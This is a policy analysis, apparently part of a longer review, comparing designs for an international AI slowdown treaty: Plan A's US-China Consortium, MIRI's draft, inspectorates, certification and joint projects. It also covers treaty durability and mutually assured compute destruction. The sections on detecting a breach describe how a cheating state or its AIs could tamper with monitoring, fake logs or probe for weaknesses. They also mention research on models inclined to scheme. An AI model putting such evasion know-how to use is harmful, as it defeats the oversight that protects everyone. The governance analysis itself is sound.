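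The scenario's example, which the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length, is set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. The method would be worth a lot of money. It would also undermine the usual safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe, because developers study a model before release and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards. Any covert project could use the method too.

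Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice the result and argue about it in public. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They "bargain and threaten" and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators then work out the details. In this scenario, a practice would eventually be banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe.

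This dispute is fairly easy to settle because the ban hurts both countries about equally. It would be harder if the method mattered much more to one side, for example because it ran well only on Chinese chips. Xi would then be giving up an advantage, and the president would have to offer something in return or make a more serious threat.

### The missing procedures

The July 2026 critique calls Plan A only half of a deal. The critic finds plenty of detail on how governments would see all use of compute and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but almost nothing on how they would agree what the compute may be used for. Without a way to agree on this, the critic argues, the deal only helps the two powers use force with better information.

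Agreements between equals usually narrow the range of possible outcomes, so that the stronger side doesn't win every argument. The critic's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of raw power. Officials in Beijing or Washington would want to know what happens between noticing a dangerous project and crippling the other country's economy. The critic asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" if the answer is that leaders shout at each other.

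The critic also sees little reason to expect wise decisions from a body that weighs opinions by power. In the scenario, the Consortium keeps publicly released AIs bad at AI research, extends verification to robots and pauses capability growth at the right time. The critic argues that the authors can't be sure it would do any of this without a decision procedure. The authors want a deal because competition between companies has bad effects, but governments inside a Consortium would have their own incentives, and nobody can look for the bad ones until someone describes how the Consortium would work.

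Leaders also have limited time. The commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement who imagined an Indian company's vague paper about training data also imagined what would happen after rivals copied the method. A month later, researchers report that it may make models slightly more inclined to scheme. It takes the American regulator another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East and a conference about the environment. He must then convince other leaders that he would go to war over a test score, after an earlier alarm about a different score came to nothing. Another reader asked whether the plan overrated personal diplomacy, since international cooperation normally follows set procedures.

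Responding to the critique, one of the scenario's authors said the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best, but that the author would gladly adopt a better proposal. The author argued that even if nations had to "muddle through" case by case, transparency and the threat to data centres would make things much better than they are now. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection that governments would hesitate to sign such a deal.

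The WTO is a weaker model than the critique suggests. Its members must accept a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so a powerful country can't vote down a ruling it dislikes. But in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked appointments to it. Procedures restrain a great power only as long as it tolerates them, although the United States tolerated these for more than twenty years, longer than Plan A is meant to last.

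### What happens while governments disagree

The critic suspects that the gap in Plan A exists because a procedure that suits the United States will tend not to suit China. With only two members, nobody can break a tie, and neither government would want to give other countries the deciding vote. But the two governments could agree on a default rule for what companies may do while the governments disagree, and such a rule can treat both sides alike.

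The default matters a great deal. Suppose each country's regulators, independently of one another, misjudge one method in five, mistaking a dangerous one for safe or a safe one for dangerous.

| Default rule | Dangerous methods that go ahead | Safe methods that stay banned |
|---|---|---|
| Banned until both governments approve | 4 percent | 36 percent |
| Allowed until both governments object | 36 percent | 4 percent |

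The gap would be smaller in practice because both sets of regulators would read the same published research and make some of the same mistakes. The continual-learning method would have stayed banned without a phone call under the first rule, while the Chinese company could have continued until Xi gave way under the second.

The first rule suits a slowdown better, because banning a method by mistake wastes money and time, while permitting a dangerous one might start an intelligence explosion. However, a government could refuse approval just to hold back its rival's companies or win a concession on trade. If every ban applied to both countries, as in the scenario, a government that abused its veto would also hold back its own companies.

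### MIRI's council and technical body

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes a cautious approach to individual training runs by requiring inspectors from both powers to approve each one in the monitored band. It also sets up two bodies to manage the limits.

The Executive Council decides policy. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus, so each has a veto. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs, classifying research and collecting information. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. The Technical Body can require tests of newly trained models to check whether the limits still make sense, and it proposes changes to them.

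If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General may immediately change the caps on training runs, the size limit for unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

A deadlock in the Council leaves the existing limit in place, but that limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the ban on research failed, algorithms could keep becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if one power vetoed a lower cap, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP after 15 months would be equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A safer design would lower the cap automatically every year unless both powers agreed to keep it.

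Other states can join, but they have no vote in the Council unless it admits them as members. They can recommend amendments, and the Council can invite them to take part in its debates. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add some states with significant power or leverage over AI, but they want any change to need the agreement of only a few parties, so that the agreement stays flexible. Adding members would make changes harder to pass. If each member independently objected to one proposal in ten, a council of two would block 19 percent of proposals and a council of ten would block 65 percent.

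Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing doesn't recognise it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

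The draft's inspection rules have a serious gap, because the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. Once the Council does, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, though no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would close most of the gap. For now the draft relies on the two powers' own intelligence services, and the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments.

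A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the dispute continues, the Council can investigate, and if it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. This process would suit a dispute with a smaller country, but if China accused the United States, a finding would presumably need an American vote. The draft then allows a state with credible evidence to act alone, using sabotage or military force as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A dispute between the two leading powers could therefore still end in force, as the critic fears under Plan A, but only after deadlines and a formal exchange of evidence that might calm it.

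The two founding powers, and any others they admit, can amend the agreement by consensus. All parties meet every three years to review how it works. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. The rule is meant to deter governments from leaving in order to race, and few would do so on those terms, but some might refuse to join because of it.

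### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Many proposals take the IAEA as their model, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. An AI version would employ inspectors from many countries to count chips and check training runs against the agreed limits. Smaller states could then rely on its findings instead of trusting the United States or China.

Treaties, rather than the inspectorate, would usually set the limits. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA inspects, the Non-Proliferation Treaty determines which states may have the weapons, and agreements such as START limited the American and Soviet arsenals. The two superpowers checked each other's compliance with START instead of relying on the IAEA. A slowdown has to restrain the two countries that lead in AI, so it would need an agreement like START as well as an inspectorate.

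Enforcement would run into the same problem. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Its inspectors also depend on intelligence from member states, which helped them find undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would need similar help from the powers they were supposed to watch.

### Certified regulators and trade rules

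Certification would leave national regulators in charge and give an outside body the power to judge them. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or AI systems. Its members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts to prevent money laundering.

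*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines certification with an inspectorate. National regulators would require risk assessments and approval in advance, reports on how data centres are used, and checks before release. The rules would depend on how much compute a developer uses. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators and align their rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states certified by the agency could import advanced chips.

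During a slowdown, members would agree on a ceiling for training runs, national regulators would enforce it, and the agency would audit the regulators. If the Chinese regulator approved a run above the ceiling, China would risk its certificate and part of its trade. This arrangement could fit into Plan A with little change, since the Consortium already leaves regulation to each state. It would give governments a penalty to use before they threatened each other's data centres.

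The penalty works best on countries that depend on others for chips, so it would weaken as China built its own industry. Cutting off a large economy over one disputed training method would also hurt everybody, so members might prefer to ignore the violation. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, deals with a similar problem by putting countries on a list for closer monitoring before it calls for stronger measures. An AI organisation could do the same, though a warning that took a year to have any effect would be too slow if research were moving very fast. Trager and colleagues designed their system for civilian AI, so members of a slowdown would need another way to check military projects.

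### A single joint project

In the joint-project model, countries would stop developing frontier AI separately and build it together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which is very different from Plan A's Consortium despite the similar name. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban its development elsewhere but still allow AI built for narrow purposes, and they would share the benefits of MAGIC's work.

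A joint project would make it simpler to decide the pace. Its board could slow development by postponing the next training run, without comparing the progress of rival companies or asking two regulators to interpret the same rule. Inspection inside the project would also be easier, as Harack and colleagues found, though members would still have to look for secret work elsewhere. But a mistake by the board would affect all frontier development at once, and whoever controlled the board would control the most capable AI in the world.

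MAGIC does not try to show that a worldwide ban is politically feasible. Forethought has suggested a more practical historical model, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. When Intelsat began in 1964, each member's votes depended on its investment. The United States held about 61 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make important ones alone. A similar rule could let the largest investor in an AI project veto a faster schedule while preventing it from speeding up without partners.

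Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a joint project for frontier training runs that would include only the United States and its allies. That would leave China with the same reason to race as before, and it would be a slowdown only if China joined or accepted a matching limit. If China joined, voting by investment would become a problem, because the American and Chinese governments would have to agree which of them was the larger partner.

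A joint project may be more useful at the end of a halt, as in MIRI's plan, than at the beginning. By the end, the two powers would have worked together on inspections for years, and their companies' leads would matter less.

### The UN's call for a framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments to build an international system but has not chosen between these designs. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day,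 he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres had spoken more directly about slowing down in September. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses won't solve the problem, and that slowing AI when the risks become too great would take "more than good intentions". This is close to the argument for an enforced slowdown, but a government could adopt all the measures he listed in November without capping anyone's compute or capability.

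Guterres also wants to involve far more countries than MIRI or the AI Futures Project would at the start. AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", he said in Shanghai in July, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. But the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported.

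| Design | Who belongs | Who sets and changes limits | Who inspects | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A's Consortium** | The United States and China, then others | Each state for its own companies, with bargaining over disagreements | Auditors from both powers, and anyone who reads the research | Leaders bargain and threaten |
| **MIRI's draft** | Any state, but at first only two on the Council | The Council by consensus, with 30-day emergency changes | The Technical Body and both powers | A timetable, then the Council, then action by individual states |
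| **Inspectorate** | Most states | A separate treaty | International staff | Referral to the Security Council, if it copies the IAEA |
| **Certification** | States whose regulators pass | Members agree on standards and national regulators apply them | An international body audits the regulators | Loss of the certificate and of trade |
| **Joint project** | States that contribute | The project's board | Members, who must also watch for outside projects | A vote, perhaps weighted by investment |
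| **UN framework** | All UN members | Undecided | Independent overseers, not yet chosen | Undecided |

Many of those members have priorities other than the pace of frontier AI. In their closing statement, participants at the Barbados summit asked for more investment in AI in the Global South, and some proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. These priorities could help a slowdown, because a coalition that controlled the chip supply could offer access to chips in return for membership, an incentive that Scher and colleagues also suggest.

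The United States, which opposes new international oversight bodies for AI, is the main obstacle. It also regulates AI lightly at home. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September Trump brought together leading executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. If each state in a Consortium regulated its own companies, American companies would for now largely regulate themselves.

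Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will do most of the work. A year is very little time to agree on binding limits, since the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, but it might be enough to set up a testing body. The IAEA began work more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and governments could likewise appoint inspectors first and negotiate limits later.

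## How long would a deal hold, and what follows if it ends?

The Plan A scenario puts the chance that its deal dissolves or weakens badly before 2040 at about 50 percent. One of its authors estimates 35 to 40 percent for the first five years alone, with wide error bars. About half of that is the chance that the deal ends outright, and the rest is the chance that it survives but no longer works properly.

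Together, these figures imply that the deal becomes less likely to collapse the longer it lasts. If it has a 62.5 percent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2034 and a 50 percent chance of lasting until 2040, a deal that reaches 2034 has an 80 percent chance of lasting until 2040. If the yearly risk of collapse stayed constant, that chance would be 57 percent. The author who gave the five-year estimate thinks better AIs would help governments develop technology that stabilises the deal, but admits AI progress might also destabilise it.

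### Why duration decides between the plans

If a deal will probably end soon, it makes sense to do as much safety research as possible while it lasts, which means building capable AIs early and using them for that research. If the deal will probably last for generations, researchers can put off each dangerous step until they know more.

Suppose Plan A takes 10 years and carries a 10 percent risk that regulators let AI become too capable, while a long halt takes 30 years but cuts that risk to 2 percent. Suppose also that if either deal collapses early, the race that follows has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the total risk depends on the stability of the deal.

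| Yearly chance of collapse | Risk of catastrophe under Plan A | Risk under a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 26 percent | 40 percent |
| 2 percent | 17 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 12 percent | 9 percent |

In this example, the halt is better only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 1 percent. The authors' 50 percent estimate implies a yearly chance of about 6 percent, which would give a 30-year halt a 15 percent chance of lasting.

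The example treats both collapses as equally dangerous, although Plan A would leave far more compute for a new race than the halt would. Even so, with a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, the halt would be the better choice only if the race after Plan A were more than 84 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

Whether a halt would be easier to maintain matters much more. Some critics of Plan A think it would be, because "train nothing new" is a simple rule, whereas Plan A requires governments to keep deciding what is safe. If a halt had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year and Plan A had a 5 percent chance, the halt would do better, at 14 percent compared with 26 percent for Plan A. The author who gave the five-year estimate guesses that a halt would be less stable than Plan A, but isn't confident.

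Fear of AI may not be enough to hold either deal together. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader argued that each power could always gain an advantage by building AI slightly more capable than the agreed limit. More fearful governments would set a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. Another reader replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The first reader's argument is more convincing for small violations than for large ones, since a government that fears superintelligence has little reason to build it alone. A deal may therefore erode for years before any government openly leaves.

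### The START treaties

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites START, the series of American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, as a warning, saying it fell apart after thirty years. The first treaty was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. According to CISAC's *New START's Final Year* (2025), New START reduced both arsenals to levels not seen since the 1960s.

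Both sides suspended inspections under the treaty in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*, 2026). For almost six years before that, it was the kind of weakened agreement that makes up half of the author's five-year estimate.

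The two governments had time to replace New START, which they extended by five years in 2021. Two years later, the arms control specialist Ed Ifft warned that they might "fritter away" the time and face another crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, possibly with a new American administration. The warning proved correct. The Star's *Trump balks at nuclear limit extension, calls for new US-China-Russia deal* (2026) reports that Russia offered to extend the limits for another year, but Trump refused because he wanted a "better agreement" that included China.

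China was never part of these treaties, but the Quincy Institute explains that its absence did little harm because its arsenal was much smaller. By March 2026, the Atlantic Council (2026) was complaining that China was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces while refusing to negotiate. Concerns about countries outside the agreement had also contributed to the end of two other treaties. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited the threat of missiles from smaller hostile states. When it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating, but American officials also objected that the treaty left China free to build the banned missiles.

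An AI deal between two powers would face this problem sooner, because Plan A deliberately helps other countries catch up. If Europe or India reached the frontier in 2034 without having joined, both founding powers would have a new reason to leave. The deal therefore needs to admit such countries before they become powerful. It also should not have an expiry date that lets one president end it by doing nothing.

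The American-Russian record is still better than the authors' estimate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 31, whereas Plan A needs only 11. But neither country could gain much by leaving a nuclear treaty, since a few hundred extra warheads matter little to a country that already has thousands. A head start towards superintelligence might be decisive, so an AI deal would probably be less stable.

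### Iran and Antarctica

The Iran nuclear agreement shows that a deal can fail even when inspectors find no cheating. Iran and six world powers reached it in July 2015, and it took effect the following January. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Trump, who had opposed the agreement before he took office, withdrew the United States in May 2018, partly because some of the limits would expire. The Senate had never ratified the agreement as a treaty, so he didn't need anyone's approval.

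Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Under the deal, it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. In 2023 an American defence official put the time at about 12 days. Replacing the deal was much harder than ending it. In April 2026, after a war and a ceasefire, another round of American-Iranian talks ended without an agreement, according to the newsletter Foreign Exchanges.

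This precedent is the more worrying one for AI. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a one in five chance of producing a president who wanted to leave, the deal would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both. Senate ratification might help, but it didn't stop presidents from leaving the two missile treaties.

The Antarctic Treaty is a more encouraging example. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959, and it has been in force since 1961. It bans military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica and lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. It survived the Cold War, but nobody had much to gain by breaking it. The most useful lesson comes from 1991, when its members agreed to ban mining before any company had started, so there were no mining employees, investors or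 lobbyists to defend the industry. AI companies already have all three, and the companies would grow enormously under Plan A.

However, a treaty can last a long time without working. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until the early 1990s.

### How compute destruction would work

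When a nuclear treaty ends, neither country can double its arsenal in a week. If Plan A's deal ended, the world's accumulated compute might allow an intelligence explosion within days. Mutually assured compute destruction, the authors' remedy, would remove the compute added since the deal began. Kokotajlo explained it to 80,000 Hours, and Davidson gives further details in his essay for Forethought:

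1. Each country keeps about as much compute as it had before the deal in storage that its rival can't threaten.
2. It builds its new data centres in a third country that its rival could easily invade. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. The hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy.
3. The new chips work only while they receive encrypted permission messages from the rival. American chips need messages from China, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States.
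4. Chip factories and robots go into special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Otherwise they could quickly replace the lost data centres.
5. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and moves to seize the data centres. The owner destroys its own chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
6. The country that broke the deal can do the same to its rival.

Either method might be enough, but Kokotajlo recommends using both because someone might hack the permission system or build a secret way around it, and a building's location is harder to fake. A suitable location also makes it less likely that destroying a data centre would start a war. Kokotajlo wants the arrangement to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp". If China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, near Washington, the conflict could easily escalate.

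He would accept other hosts if Canadians objected. A country such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might welcome the influence that came with the data centres and could ask to own some of them. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that Mongolia's electricity grid has a capacity of about two gigawatts, roughly twice what the reader thought one recent training run had used. One of the announcement's authors replied that AI would need new power stations anyway, so companies could build them in Mongolia.

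Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a forerunner of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. Under their proposal, a state has to find its own way to attack a rival's data centres, whereas Plan A's treaty would make them easy to destroy from the start.

### Detecting a breach and acting in time

Davidson raises three challenges. First, the rival must notice a breach quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a warning that also takes days may come too late. He suggests that a cheating country might tamper with the monitoring equipment, start the explosion in secret and keep copying the new models and methods to a safe place. It would also prepare to defend its data centres and to attack its rival's as soon as anyone noticed. Even if it then lost its data centres, the copies would give it a head start in rebuilding.

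A cheater might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but he admits this is difficult because people trying to strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

Kokotajlo relies on total research transparency to detect cheating quickly. Auditors who visited once a month would give a company weeks to cheat between visits, and the company might persuade them that dangerous training was harmless safety research. If the logs from research data centres appeared online immediately, rival companies and foreign governments could spot the problem at once. This works well against a company whose violations show up in its logs, but it doesn't help much against a government that can produce convincing false ones. If the logs suddenly stopped, that would also be a warning.

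The second challenge is to destroy the compute quickly. The cheater might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. It could also disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres.

A third AI power would complicate this further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, but China and Europe might instead carry out an intelligence explosion together. So following the advice to bring other powers into the deal early, which the START treaties support, would make this part of the deal harder to enforce.

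### Why the nuclear comparison may point the wrong way

The third challenge, which worries Davidson most, is whether a government would choose to destroy the data centres. Under Plan A, if China broke the deal, the United States might not destroy Chinese data centres because China would then destroy American ones. The fear of retaliation would then protect the country that broke the deal. In nuclear deterrence, the same fear has the desired effect of preventing first use, since the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back.

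Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion in 2040. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it can keep them and join the race. The first choice does immediate and certain harm to its companies and citizens. It also leaves China with a smaller share of the world's compute, as Davidson's figures show:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
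| Total compute under the deal in 2040 | 35 percent | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| Compute in protected storage | 80 percent | 8 percent | 12 percent |

China has more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards. So if China only wants to win the race, it has a strong reason not to carry out its threat. If China breaks the deal, a United States with the same goal has a strong reason to carry out its own threat, because the destruction would increase its advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. The arrangement therefore deters China much better than it deters the United States.

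China would still gain something from destroying the data centres. A race with the stored chips would be much slower than one with all the compute of 2040, which would give both governments time to negotiate and safety researchers time to work. But Chinese leaders would value that time only if they feared a fast intelligence explosion more than they feared losing. Davidson concludes that the threat depends on both governments staying convinced that misaligned AI is dangerous, even as leaders change and public support fades.

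The economic cost would be enormous, because the rival would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which Davidson thinks would make up most of the physical economy. He cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American controls on its chip exports as a small preview of the political resistance. The threat would also become less believable over time, even as the need for it grew. In 2030 there would be few new data centres to lose. By the late 2030s, when an explosion would be much faster, stopping one would mean wrecking an economy that depended on AI for almost everything.

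Another reader of the announcement argued that states rarely choose open destruction when they have quieter options. Some Americans seriously proposed a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never started one. The reader expected steady, deniable interference too mild to provoke retaliation, and compute destruction would do little to deter such interference.

### No clear alarm

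A critic of Plan A described another advantage of nuclear deterrence in an exchange with the AI Futures Project. Radar stations in places such as Greenland and Siberia can detect missiles after launch, and each side knows that the other can detect them. The start of a dangerous intelligence explosion would have no equally clear signal. The critic compares the warning to a nuclear alarm that consisted of a panel of experts, who often disagree, agreeing that someone might have launched missiles.

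Leaders who expected such confusion would doubt that their rival would ever act on a real AI danger. They would have more reason to fear that it might act for another purpose, such as exploiting an economic advantage. Kokotajlo himself lists an unrelated war, such as one over Taiwan, among the events that could lead to the data centres being destroyed. This may be the right policy, because countries at war would be tempted to race, but it would mean that a territorial dispute could destroy much of the world economy.

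Davidson suggests that governments could remove their own hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval whenever they detected a violation. Unclear evidence makes this very risky. If such a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of mistaking innocent activity for a violation, it would have a 12 percent chance of attacking by mistake within 11 years.

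A better trigger would be an event both sides could observe directly, such as a data centre shutting out inspectors or ceasing to publish its logs for an agreed number of hours. Governments could then leave disputes about dangerous research to ordinary diplomacy. This trigger would still miss an intelligence explosion hidden behind false logs, but it would make an attack by mistake or on a false pretext less likely.

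### The authors' replies

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson and the critic among the constructive opponents of *AI 2040*. When 80,000 Hours put Davidson's argument to Kokotajlo, he agreed that the cost of destroying the data centres would be huge but said this was intentional, because governments would threaten to do it over tariffs if it were cheap. He wants the cost to be high enough that governments would destroy data centres only to prevent something worse, and would settle lesser disputes with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. A project would be less likely to go ahead the more it frightened other countries.

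He also admitted that the threat might fail. In his example, the deal has worked well for several years when the United States elects a president who strongly favours AI. Researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to ruin their economies. The United States calls their bluff, and everyone hopes the companies are right.

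Kokotajlo thinks even this would be much better than today's race. The world would have had several more years to study AI and criticise the companies' safety arguments, and the other governments would have judged the remaining risk to be fairly low. The governments' judgement is a weak reassurance, because it might be wrong. Kokotajlo's greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and destroying compute would not protect against a danger that nobody recognises.

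He also said he would be very happy with a version of the plan that, like Davidson's alternative, limited chips instead of algorithms.

### Who would be ahead after a collapse?

If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. Davidson points out that China is now well behind the United States in compute and in its ability to develop better algorithms. Plan A would largely close both gaps, because China's share of compute would grow and American companies would have to publish their methods.

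If both sides did destroy them, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute, but it would have learned the best algorithms and probably how to make the most advanced chips. Since it is stronger in manufacturing, it might rebuild faster. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, which he considers the worst possible concentration of power. But he calls this objection "far from decisive", because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

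A reader of the announcement raised a similar concern, asking whether the pause would use up the whole American lead. A co-author replied that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors, would make everyone very confident that no secret project existed. China would then be unlikely to get ahead in secret while the deal lasted, but the co-author didn't address what would happen if it collapsed. The reader had pointed out that dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build superintelligence by then.

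One claimed benefit of the plan is that AI would spread, so rivals with similar AI could keep each other in check. That is plausible while inspections continue and each side can see what the other is doing. If the deal collapsed, having similar AI could make the race more desperate, because each side would have a real chance of winning and little time to find out what the other was doing.

Davidson would like a version of Plan A that does more to preserve the current balance. For example, the United States could keep a larger share of new compute, or companies could share their methods only with regulators. Such terms would protect the United States better if the deal failed, but would give China less reason to sign or stay in it.

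## Would the regime concentrate power?

The authors of Plan A want to prevent any company or government from using superintelligence to rule everyone else. Their method is to have governments license chip sales, inspect data centres and ban dangerous research. Critics think these powers could help to create the very dictatorship that the authors fear. They have four different dangers in mind:

- Governments could read what people do with AI.
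- The officials who run the regime could use it against their opponents.
- The United States and China could impose rules on countries that never agreed to them.
- The system could outlast the danger that justified it, because nobody could dismantle it.

A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about another. For example, Chinese inspectors in an American data centre make it harder for the US government to cheat on the deal but don't make an American's conversations with a chatbot any more private.

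### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The dilemma predates Plan A. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but if enough people could, someone would. If a million people had the means and each had a one in a million chance of using them in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 percent.

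Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological progress will at some point produce something so dangerous that it would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing crimes and acting together. To illustrate extreme prevention, he imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would screen for suspicious behaviour. He also warned that a system capable of total surveillance creates a risk of tyranny even if its builders mean well.

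Plan A needs far less than this at first. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can monitor data centres instead of people. But this will only remain enough if algorithms improve slowly. By MIRI's figures, if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers within about four years. A regime that failed to slow algorithmic progress would have to either tolerate secret projects or monitor people's homes.

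### What governments could read

Plan A would run nearly all AI in data centres with network taps, which let inspectors check what the chips are computing. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the critic who called Plan A half of a deal argues that governments could use the same taps to read what people and AIs write to each other. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, a government with this access could follow almost everything that matters. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

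Inspectors don't need to read any of this, because a sealed computer could recheck a few computations and report only whether the results matched. But governments could also use the taps for reading, and users could not easily tell whether theirs did.

The main protection is zero data retention, meaning companies don't store users' conversations. The critic reports that Plan A sets three worldwide caps on compute, based on how much of this protection the compute offers. The last column divides each cap among 8 billion people.

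| Protection for users' records | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100,000 | One chip for every 80,000 people |
| Partial ("probabilistic") | 100 million | One chip for every 80 people |
| None | 100 billion | 12.5 chips each |

If companies used all the compute that the caps allow, about one millionth of it would have full protection. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, 100,000 chips could give everyone in the world about 1,000 tokens a day, or a page or two of text. That is enough to ask a few sensitive questions privately, but not to run an AI all day. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also restricts full protection to models behind the frontier, so people with something to hide from their government would have to use weaker AI than the government does.

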